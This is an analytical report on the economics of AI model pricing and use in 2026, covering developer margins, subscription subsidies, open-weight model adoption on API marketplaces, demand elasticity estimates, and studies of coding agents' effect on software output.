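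OpenAI has not published figures for some of its savings. It describes the savings from load balancing, or distributing requests better among GPUs, as dramatic. It also used Sol to tune the serving setup for different prompt and output lengths. These changes might have helped Luna more than Sol.

But the savings would have to be very large to explain the whole price cut. Suppose Luna's new output price of $1.20 just covers its cost. If that cost had fallen by 30%, it was about $1.70 before, and the launch price of $6 was 3.5 times that. Even if load balancing and the other changes had also halved the cost, the launch price would still have been about 1.7 times the original cost. So either Luna had a wide profit margin at launch or OpenAI now sells it at a loss.

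Competition gave OpenAI a reason to give up some of that margin. Luna launched at the same input price as Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model at the time. After the cut, its input price was a fifth of Haiku's, and Willison noted that Luna had also become cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. He moved one of his demonstration sites from Gemini to Luna.

### Capacity and demand

The supply of hardware is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. The capacity estimate combines chip sales with an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, the same factors that limit speed in Erdil's model. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold, which alone would have cut the cost of running an agent by about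 43% if the price of computing power had stayed the same.

Greater capacity doesn't guarantee lower prices, because demand is growing too. In June, *The Epoch Brief* reported an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. Flagship prices rose for most of 2026 while small models became cheaper. This fits the prediction, although the newer flagships may also cost more to run.

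### Losses and the cost of the next model

Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI usage as "still partially subsidized" and predicts that investors will demand higher prices. OpenAI's accounts appear to support this. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that the company's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, on third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion. OpenAI therefore spent $2.09 for every dollar it earned that quarter. The loss leaves out another $2.6 billion in stock awards to staff, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

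But much of that money went to research, salaries and training future models rather than answering customers' requests. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, is a better guide to whether prices cover serving costs. OpenAI's gross margin was 28% in 2024 and 43% in 2025, according to leaked accounts cited by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Arize says the Financial Times verified the accounts. If the margin was still 43% in the third quarter of 2026, serving would have cost about $5.7 billion and everything else about $15.2 billion.

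A company can therefore make money on every token and still lose money overall. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion creating a model that costs $2 per million tokens to serve. At a price of $10 per million, each million tokens contributes $8, and the developer recovers its investment after selling 500 trillion tokens. At $4, each million contributes only $2, so it has to sell four times as many. Both prices cover the cost of serving, but the developer can fund its next model at the lower price only if customers buy enough additional tokens.

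Anthropic's accounts look healthier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Bloomberg figures showing third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, or about 59% of its revenue. That includes training, so the computing needed to serve customers cost less. Before these figures came out, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) had estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%.

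In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an application to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz reports from the filing that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing capacity. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would last 20 years, so Anthropic is counting on enormous growth. If it sells less than it expects, a price that covers its costs today may not cover them later.

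### Flat-rate subscriptions

The clearest subsidy is in monthly plans. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, bought OpenAI's and Anthropic's subscriptions and ran coding agents until they reached the plans' limits. Arize reports that a fully used $200 ChatGPT Pro plan provided up to $14,000 of tokens a month at API prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving tokens costs about a quarter of the API price, so OpenAI would spend about $3,500 a month on such a customer.

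Most subscribers use far less than their full allowance. OpenAI breaks even if subscribers use 5.7% of their allowance on average ($200 ÷ $3,500), and Anthropic breaks even at about 10%. For example, 100 OpenAI subscribers pay $20,000 a month. If three use their whole allowance and the rest use 1% each, serving them costs about $13,900. If six use their whole allowance, it costs about $24,300, and the plan loses money.

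Agents threaten this arrangement because they can keep working through the night. Anthropic introduced separate limits on agent use in June. Subscribers may well face more such limits, but API prices wouldn't have to rise, since API customers pay for each token they use.

SemiAnalysis's estimate also suggests that Luna's reduced price could still cover the cost of serving it. If that cost was a quarter of the launch price, or $1.50 per million output tokens, savings of 30% would lower it to about $1.04, just under the new price. But the estimate is a rough average, and Luna's own cost may be quite different.

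### Prices from independent hosts

Independent hosts provide evidence about serving costs that doesn't depend on the leading developers' accounts. They rent out open-weight models that someone else paid to train, so they have no research budget to recover. Erdil compared his cost estimates with hosts' prices in 2024 and found that the hosts charged less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs. Fireworks, the fastest host using Nvidia GPUs, charged 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B.

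In 2026, open-weight models are priced much lower than closed flagships. Arize lists output prices of $4.40 per million tokens for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also quotes an analyst who argues that if GLM-5.2 is profitable at that price, closed developers could have margins above 90%. Claude Fable 5, at $50, would have such a margin if it cost no more to run than GLM-5.2. If it cost five times as much to run, the margin would be 56%. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so outsiders can't tell which margin is closer to the truth.

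In March 2025, DeepSeek reported a theoretical profit of 545% over its serving costs, which means revenue at full list prices would be 6.45 times those costs. Its actual revenue was lower because most use was free or discounted.

A low price doesn't prove that a host covers its costs, since investors may be paying for its growth. Whether it does also depends on how long its GPUs last. Yuan and Long's eight-GPU server costs $21 an hour if it lasts two years but $11 if it lasts four. Electricity accounts for $1 of the hourly cost. A company with idle GPUs can therefore reduce its losses by selling tokens at any price above the cost of electricity, even if that price is too low to pay for replacing the GPUs.

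OpenAI's and Anthropic's company-wide margins cover API sales and subscriptions across both flagship and small models, so they can't show whether any single model, such as Luna, is profitable. If investors forced prices up, customers for whom a current open-weight model is good enough could still rent one from a host at a price close to the cost of running it.

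## Usage data from API marketplaces

API marketplaces such as OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway count the tokens that each model handles, so their data can show which models customers use, while posted prices show only what customers could pay. In July 2026, open-weight models processed 36% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for only 8.6% of the spending. Customers there have been moving work to cheaper models, yet their total spending has risen. It is harder to establish how much of that increase came from lower prices.

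### What marketplaces record

OpenRouter, the largest marketplace, gives developers a single API for hundreds of models. Customers buy credit, paying a 5.5% fee, and choose a model for each request. If several companies host the model, the customer can pick one or let OpenRouter choose by price and speed. OpenRouter publishes each model's prices and token counts, and sorts a sample of requests by subject.

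Vercel's gateway works similarly. More than 200,000 teams had used it by April 2026, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026). *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*, from the private-company research firm Sacra, describes OpenRouter's typical customer as a developer looking for the cheapest useful model, and Vercel's as a team that already builds its apps on Vercel. Many large companies run private gateways instead.

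Neither marketplace's data includes requests that customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, or work done on monthly subscriptions. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately young companies that build apps (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025). Customers there use nearly half of their tokens for programming and about 15% for role-play.

Marketplace customers can switch models unusually easily. Switching takes one line of code on Vercel, where teams that send more than 10 million requests a month regularly use 35 models on average. By contrast, Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the companies renting models from Microsoft's Azure cloud in mid-2025 used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to a single model. Marketplace customers therefore probably respond to prices faster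 than most businesses do.

Spending figures from these marketplaces are partly estimates. Vercel values every request at the model developer's list price because many teams use its gateway with their own OpenAI or Anthropic accounts. Its figures therefore leave out negotiated discounts. Databricks, which publishes a similar index for thousands of large companies, also uses list prices and counts cache reads at their lower rate. Because of that lower rate, the average price per token falls when agents work in longer sessions, even if nobody changes models.

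Token shares also overstate an open-weight model's share of the work if it needs more tokens than a closed model for the same job. Vercel's definition, however, understates the open-weight share, because it counts only what four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) serve themselves and omits open-weight models from anyone else.

### Cheaper but less used in 2025

Demirer and colleagues collected OpenRouter's prices from July 2023 and its daily token counts for 2025. They matched these to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks, and fitted an equation to 152 models:

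log(price) = a + b × index score + c × open-weight + other characteristics

Here "open-weight" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. The estimate of c was about −2.0, and e⁻² is 0.135, so an open-weight model cost about 87% less per input token than a closed model with the same score. Other versions of the equation gave 85% to 91%, and Demirer and colleagues round the gap to 90%.

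The 87% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of 67% to 94%. It adjusts for each developer's general price level, so it relies on the few developers that offer both open-weight and closed models. It also measures the price gap per token. If open-weight models need 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens per answer, as Nous Research found for an earlier generation, a 90% discount per token becomes a discount of 60% to 85% per answer.

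Even a 60% saving is large, yet most customers didn't take it. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open-weight models stayed below 30% of tokens, but in their weekly figures the share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

They suggest that the index may miss differences in quality that matter to customers, or that customers may undervalue open-weight models because of weaker brands, worries about privacy or a lack of support. Customers were choosing sensibly if the first explanation is right, but if the second is, many were paying several times more than they needed to.

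The argument that benchmarks miss some differences in quality is strongest for programming. None of the eight benchmarks tests a long session in which an agent edits files and runs tests, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in that kind of work. Programmers also used the highest-scoring models of any group, averaging 0.51 on the index's 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.32 for translation. A coding agent can build on its own mistake for another 40 steps, while a wrong translation may be easy to fix.

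But customers also overpaid when there was hardly any difference in quality. Companies that hosted the same open-weight model often charged very different prices for it, and the expensive ones kept some of their customers. Faster hosts tended to charge more, which explains part of the price difference. The rest suggests that some customers weren't comparing prices between hosts, and they may well overlook cheaper models too.

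Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop in the open-weight share after August 2025 to closed models from xAI, above all Grok Code Fast 1, which was cheap and, on one popular coding app, free. Usage of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend, so the open-weight share probably fell mainly because Grok increased total usage. The drop therefore isn't good evidence of distrust.

### Open-weight models in Vercel's 2026 index

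In 2026 the open-weight share rose far above its 2025 peak. Vercel has published a monthly index since May, each issue covering the previous month. The table combines Vercel's figures with press reports on the later issues.

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending | Change in average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 61% | – |
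| May | – | under 4% | 65% | almost +20% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% | about 0 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% | −13.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% | – | −23.2% |
| September | over 70% | – | – | – |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the July figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). For August, the open-weight shares come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) and the fall in price from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported the 70% figure in October. Usage on OpenRouter also shifted toward open-weight models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that they handled 69.1% of the tokens OpenRouter attributed to named models in late August.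 His *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) includes the weekly series.

Most of the early growth came from DeepSeek, which went from less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to a quarter in July. Its V4 Flash model alone accounted for nearly a fifth of tokens but only about 1% of spending, because its price per token was about a sixteenth of the gateway's average. Google's share fell the most, from nearly 40% of tokens to 11%, mainly in personal assistants and other consumer apps. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production, so a small number of busy apps may account for much of the shift.

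Anthropic lost very little, and in July it had 30% of the tokens and 65% of the spending, at about nine times the open-weight price per token. The split was just as uneven among coding agents, where DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens and Anthropic collected more than four fifths of the money. Vercel concludes that customers first decide how capable a model a task needs and then look for the best price among models of that kind, which would mean that DeepSeek and Claude Opus hardly compete.

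The increase in open-weight spending in July supports the idea that low quality had held these models back. The increase came almost entirely from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two new models built for long agent sessions, although customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models. If distrust of open-weight models had been the main obstacle, better models at higher prices shouldn't have sold so well. The index can't rule out that customers also became more comfortable with Chinese models over the same months.

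The price advantage of open-weight models is also smaller among the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the top open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much.

Vercel's figures for July show how customers can pay less per token without any model getting cheaper. The number of tokens rose by 59% and spending by 37%, and the average price per token fell by 13.6%. The whole fall came from the choice of models, since the average price would have stayed flat with June's mix of models. OpenAI's average price per token dropped by 42% in a month because 85% of its added volume went to GPT-5 Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model.

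The median team cut its cost per token by 2.9%, but results varied widely. A quarter of teams cut theirs by more than 30%, and another quarter paid at least 20% more. Teams that had been paying above the average tended to move to cheaper models, while those that had been paying below it tended to move to more expensive ones.

Prices fell faster after August. Based on the monthly changes in the table, the August price was about 80% of its April level. By October it was 43.3%, according to the Vercel figures that Woolf reproduces, which implies a further drop of about 45%. Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol during that period, and the open-weight share kept rising, so cheaper models and changes in the mix of models used probably both contributed.

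### When a lower price raises spending

Whether customers spend more after a price cut depends on how much more they buy. Economists express this as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. If the elasticity is a constant −ε,

tokens = A × price^(−ε)

spending = A × price^(1 − ε)

where A covers everything else that affects demand. Suppose the price halves. With an elasticity of −0.5, customers buy 41% more tokens and spend 29% less. At −1, they buy twice as many and spend the same. At −1.5, they buy 2.8 times as many and spend 41% more.

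Spending therefore rises only if ε is greater than 1. People in the AI industry often call this outcome the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity from price differences between companies hosting the same open-weight model on the same day. Comparing different models would be misleading because better models usually cost more and attract more customers. They used 32,539 daily observations and adjusted for each host's usual popularity and speed.

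The estimated price elasticity of a host's token use was −1.11, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.5 to −0.7. A host that cuts its price by 10% can therefore expect about 12% more tokens and slightly more revenue. But many of those tokens would otherwise have gone to another host of the same model. If every host cut its price by 10%, none would draw customers from the others, so total use would rise by less than 12%.

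For this reason, Demirer and colleagues think that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the measured response doesn't reflect customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility of a larger effect over several years, because companies need time to find uses for cheap models and build software around them.

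### OpenRouter's summer discounts

OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 allow a different test, because OpenRouter customers could buy some GPT-5.6 models at a large discount and others at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares the use of three models before and during the discount period.

Luna, Terra and Sol all went on sale on OpenRouter on July 9. From July 27 to August 14, customers got 50% off Luna and Terra. From July 30, the discount came on top of OpenAI's own price cuts, so customers paid $0.10 per million input tokens for Luna and $1.00 for Terra. These prices were 90% and 60% lower than at launch. Output and cache prices fell by the same proportions, according to LLM Gateway, another company that resells API access. Sol stayed at full price until August 17.

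| Model | Price change from July 30 | Daily tokens | Implied spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | −90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | −1.14 |
| Terra | −60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | −1.88 |
| Sol | none | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

The elasticity is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old token usage divided by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old price. For Luna, that is log(13.8) ÷ log(0.1). Assuming Luna and Terra would have grown by 11% without a discount, as Sol did, the elasticities shrink slightly, to −1.09 for Luna and −1.77 for Terra.

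The estimate of spending on Luna is low because the discount was only 50% for the first three days of the 19-day offer. If customers used Luna equally every day, they spent about 2.25 times as much as before. They probably used it less in the first three days, when it cost five times as much as it did later, so the true figure is likely between 1.4 and 2.25. The same correction barely changes the estimate for Terra.

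The discounts almost certainly caused most of the jump in use. Use of Luna and Terra rose as soon as they became cheaper, while use of Sol hardly changed. When Sol got its own 50% discount on August 17, its use jumped as well.

But these elasticities describe demand for one model in one store. They would be smaller for the whole market, for several reasons:

- The 50% discount applied only to purchases through OpenRouter. Some customers may have moved work there that they had previously sent straight to OpenAI.
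- Customers could replace other models with Luna or Terra. Use of OpenAI's older models fell slightly.
- The models were less than three weeks old when the offer began, and customers may still have been testing them. Sol's steady use is only a partial check on this, since a flagship and a small model can catch on at different speeds.
- A temporary offer encourages people to bring forward work that they would have done later anyway.

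OpenRouter tried to separate switching from new demand using market shares. Luna and Terra's share of all tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9, so OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of the gain to share taken from competitors.

Market shares can't settle this, however, because they always add up to 100%, so one model's gain appears as a loss for the others even if every additional token went to new work. Other companies' combined share fell from 92.9% to 87.6%, but they still handled more tokens than before if total use of OpenRouter grew by more than 6%. OpenRouter reports that most of the main developers gained tokens during the offer, although Anthropic did not. Measuring how much business they lost would require knowing how fast they would have grown without the discounts.

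The days after the offer are even harder to interpret. When the extra discount ended on August 14, the prices of Luna and Terra doubled, yet over the next six days customers used 38% more tokens per day from the two models than during the offer. Taken literally, that gives a positive elasticity, as if customers had bought more because the price went up.

Only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried the discounted models kept using them, and OpenRouter attributes the higher total mostly to a few large customers, which it calls "whales". A handful of companies can therefore change the total more than a doubling of the price does. A few large customers could also account for most of the 13.8-fold rise in Luna tokens, but OpenRouter has not published how that growth was spread among customers.

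### What happened when GPT-5.5 cost twice as much

Increases in per-token prices can also overstate how much more customers pay. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, but OpenRouter found that customers' actual costs rose by 49% to 92%. That would happen if customers paid for 4% to 25% fewer tokens for the same work. Newer models often need fewer tokens, so customers weren't necessarily economizing.

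This finding covers the cost of similar requests, not how many requests customers sent, so it does not measure the elasticity of demand. It does affect how to read the other numbers, because an elasticity calculated from GPT-5.5's posted price would count shorter answers as lost demand.

### Switching and new demand

Launches of new models provide some evidence on whether cheap models replace existing ones or add new use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. The two had the same price, and customers upgraded. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was cheap and fast but less capable than the leading models. Demirer and colleagues found that total use grew roughly in line with use of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and use of other popular models did not visibly fall. They found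 the same for Grok Code Fast 1.

Cheap models therefore seem to bring in work that customers would not otherwise have paid for, at least on OpenRouter. The evidence comes from comparing trends in the 20 days before and the 20 days after each launch, so a large app that happened to join OpenRouter in the same week would look like new demand, as would an app that switched to OpenRouter after buying directly from Google.

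During 2025, OpenRouter customers paid a steady average of about $1 per million input tokens, although the price of matching GPT-4's performance had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years. Customers used the savings to buy better models, and the typical score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44. In 2026, many of them moved to cheaper models instead, and the average price fell.

Total spending still rose. On Vercel's gateway, customers bought twice as many tokens in July as in May and spent 74% more. OpenRouter handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, or about 8 trillion a month. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts its later volume at about 250 trillion a month, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. If both changes cover roughly the same period, spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold.

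Lower prices can't explain that much growth. A twelvefold increase in spending after a 60% price cut would imply an elasticity of −3.7, twice the elasticity for Terra's discount, which also included switching. Much of the growth must have come from new customers, better models and the spread of agents. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Vercel's tokens used in requests that ended with a tool call rose from 32% to 59%.

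Some of the increase in spending was also unrelated to cheap models. Claude Fable 5 returned to Vercel's gateway on July 1, after US export controls had suspended it for almost three weeks, and accounted for 13.2% of that month's spending. That equals about half of the growth in total spending since June, though some customers probably used Fable in place of other expensive models. Because average prices fell that month, the 37% rise in spending could easily be mistaken for a response to lower prices.

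Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, has data on businesses outside the marketplaces. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid fell by 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents by September. The 1% of customers who spend the most, who bring in about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. If the rest account for the other 20%, they would have had to spend about 40% more to offset that cut. A single summer month may not mean much, but a strong rebound would have raised spending.

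A developer that cuts its own price can probably raise its revenue, mostly by taking business from other sellers. If all prices fell together, spending would probably drop at first and recover as customers found new uses for the cheaper tokens. Marketplace data can't show how long that would take, because customers rarely keep the same models for long enough. By November 2026, models in Vercel's data had a half-life of only six weeks, as Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, and most traffic went to models less than two months old.

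## Who builds: experiments, surveys and company reports

Marketplaces count tokens rather than people, so their data can't show whether cheaper agents bring in new builders or help existing programmers write more. Other evidence suggests both have happened. New App Store releases doubled in the first half of 2026, and people outside software jobs now get working code from an agent nearly as often as engineers do. But downloads hardly rose, and the amount of published software has grown much less than the amount of code.

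### Wider access and higher limits

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The performance effect lets anyone who keeps spending the same amount reach a higher level. Their model concerns the cost of training. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photos, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

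The same reasoning applies to people who pay to run agents. Suppose tasks come in levels of difficulty, and each level costs ten times as much as the one below it. Then

highest affordable level = log₁₀(budget ÷ cost of a level-0 task)

If a level-0 task costs $1 at first, a person with $100 and a company with $1 million can afford these levels:

| Budget | At first | After a 10-fold fall in cost | After a 1,000-fold fall |
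|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| $1 million | 6 | 7 | 9 |

After the 10-fold fall, the person can afford a task that used to cost $1,000, and the company can afford one that used to cost $10 million, so the company is still four levels ahead. If the company also raises its budget from $1 million to $10 million, it moves five levels ahead. Pilz and colleagues note that the biggest spenders have raised their budgets fastest.

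The lead matters less for work that never needs more than a certain level. If a booking website needs no more than level 5, the person catches up once costs have fallen 1,000-fold. That takes under three years if costs fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, but more than 13 years if they fall 40% a year, as in Zhu's index.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that renting through an API gives people access to models they could never afford to train. A person with $100 can run about 32 of the earlier 50-step sessions on Claude Fable 5.2, while a company with $1 million can run about 320,000 on the same model. The company's advantage is that it can retry a task many times or take on a project with thousands of tasks.

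### Trials with professional programmers

Cheap access leads to more new software partly to the extent that the tools help developers. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked recruited developers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed, finished 55.8% faster. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three later field experiments by Cui and colleagues, with 4,867 developers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most.

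METR, by contrast, found that AI slowed down experts working on code they knew well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

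METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial now spent 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new recruits spent 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

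One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that each take five hours without AI and 5% less with it. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving is 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 65 hours to about 45, a saving of 31%.

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, cites a University of Chicago study in *The productivity impact of coding agents*. In the study, companies merged 39% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) after Cursor made its agent the default.

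### People outside software jobs

The participants in all these trials could already program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studies a wider group, using about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. For each transcript, Anthropic used a model to infer the user's occupation, rate the user's knowledge of the task and judge whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure of success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

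Among sessions that changed code, 34% of those by software workers met this standard, compared with 29% of those by everyone else. Knowledge of the task made more difference. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert here if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while people with at least intermediate knowledge succeeded in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others.

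Part of the link between expertise and success may exist because users look less expert when a session goes badly. Both are rated from the same transcripts, and frequent corrections from Claude, which count as a sign of low expertise, are more likely in a session that goes badly. People outside software jobs may also know how to program, as many scientists do. The data cover only people who chose to use Claude Code, so they leave out anyone who found it too daunting to start.

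Even so, the small gap between occupations suggests that access has widened more for people who understand their own problem well than for complete beginners.

### From code to published software

A successful session doesn't always lead to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the change about five to seven months after adoption. In the table, "agents" are tools such as Claude Code that work alongside the developer, and a "commit" is a saved set of changes.

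| Measure | Autocomplete | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make its effect look larger than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, and the packaging tool Docker raised them by 23%, well below the 109% for coding agents. The effect on releases is less certain. Claude Code raised them by 29%, but estimates for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own agent were close to zero.

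Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a "weak-link" model. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With their fitted values, and with everything measured relative to its level before the tool arrived, each stage follows

output = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the input is unlimited and effort stays at 1, the first term disappears and output rises by only 59%. Repeating the calculation through files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases gives only 9% more releases, however much code the tool writes. Agents increased releases by more than that, which fits the idea that they also help with later stages. The model is a simplification, with two parameters fitted to five results. But if it is roughly right, making code even cheaper will add little unless agents also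 take over reviewing and releasing it.

In *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, Sellers (2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, that developers released about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025. Downloads rose by 2% in the first half of 2026, Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*.

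Submissions are a much worse guide than releases to how many new apps people are building. Apple announced in June that it was receiving more than 1,000 apps an hour, according to Burkhardt (2026) in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*. At that rate it would receive over 4 million in half a year, nearly eight times the number of new releases. Most submissions must therefore be updates, repeat attempts or apps that Apple rejects.

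Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on Google Play and more new Chrome extensions, but no increase in the total use of new releases in their first three months. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. They conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users and don't serve niche tastes better.

Their conclusion about niche tastes is too strong. Even if the share of apps with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps grows when releases rise by more than half. App store data also leave out software that people build for themselves or their employer. Wider access should produce tools that a single shop owner uses every day, and these may never appear in an app store.

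### Using AI and building an agent

Organisations such as the US Census Bureau and the consultancy McKinsey survey firms about whether they use AI. A firm can answer yes if its staff draft emails with a chatbot, even if it has no coding agent. Firms that do have a coding agent may never have built an agent of their own to deal with customers or process invoices. Survey figures on AI use are therefore an upper limit on how many firms have built agents.

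Repository data are a more direct measure, but they have a similar problem. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a finding that about 28.66% of GitHub repositories, the folders that hold a project's code, had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Demirer and colleagues report that Claude Code accounted for only about 5% of public commits early that year. Including other agents, and AI-written code that developers commit under their own names, would raise that figure. But developers probably use agents only occasionally in many of the repositories counted as adopters.

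More code doesn't show that a firm is getting more done. One organization interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) expected its AI-generated code to grow from about 4 million lines a year to 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase, but the interviewee had no way to put a value on it.

The heaviest users account for much of the growth, as the performance effect would suggest. Cursor reports that the most active 10% of its users consume nearly two thirds of all tokens. On average, each uses about 17 times as many tokens as a user in the other 90%.

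### How Uber spent its budget

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first three months of the year, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Tech companies move to open AI models*. In May, Uber's chief operating officer said that spending on tools like Claude Code was getting harder to justify. Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that by August, weekly agent requests had grown to 9.4 times their February level, but total spending had been stable since April. Agents now submit more than 70% of Uber's code changes.

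Uday Kiran Medisetty, an Uber engineer, broke the bill into six factors, which Port's *Inside the Software Factory* quotes:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

Uber wanted the first two factors to grow, and the number of people using AI tools more than quadrupled. To keep spending level, the company had to cut the product of the other factors by three quarters, for example by halving both requests per turn and tokens per request.

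Tool descriptions were an easily missed source of waste. With more than 100 tools installed, they added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to every prompt. In the 50-step session, 60,000 extra tokens per prompt would add about $3.50 to a $6.50 bill at Claude Fable 5's prices. Uber also capped sessions at 400,000 tokens and showed engineers the running cost. Because people often left sessions idle, it kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes.

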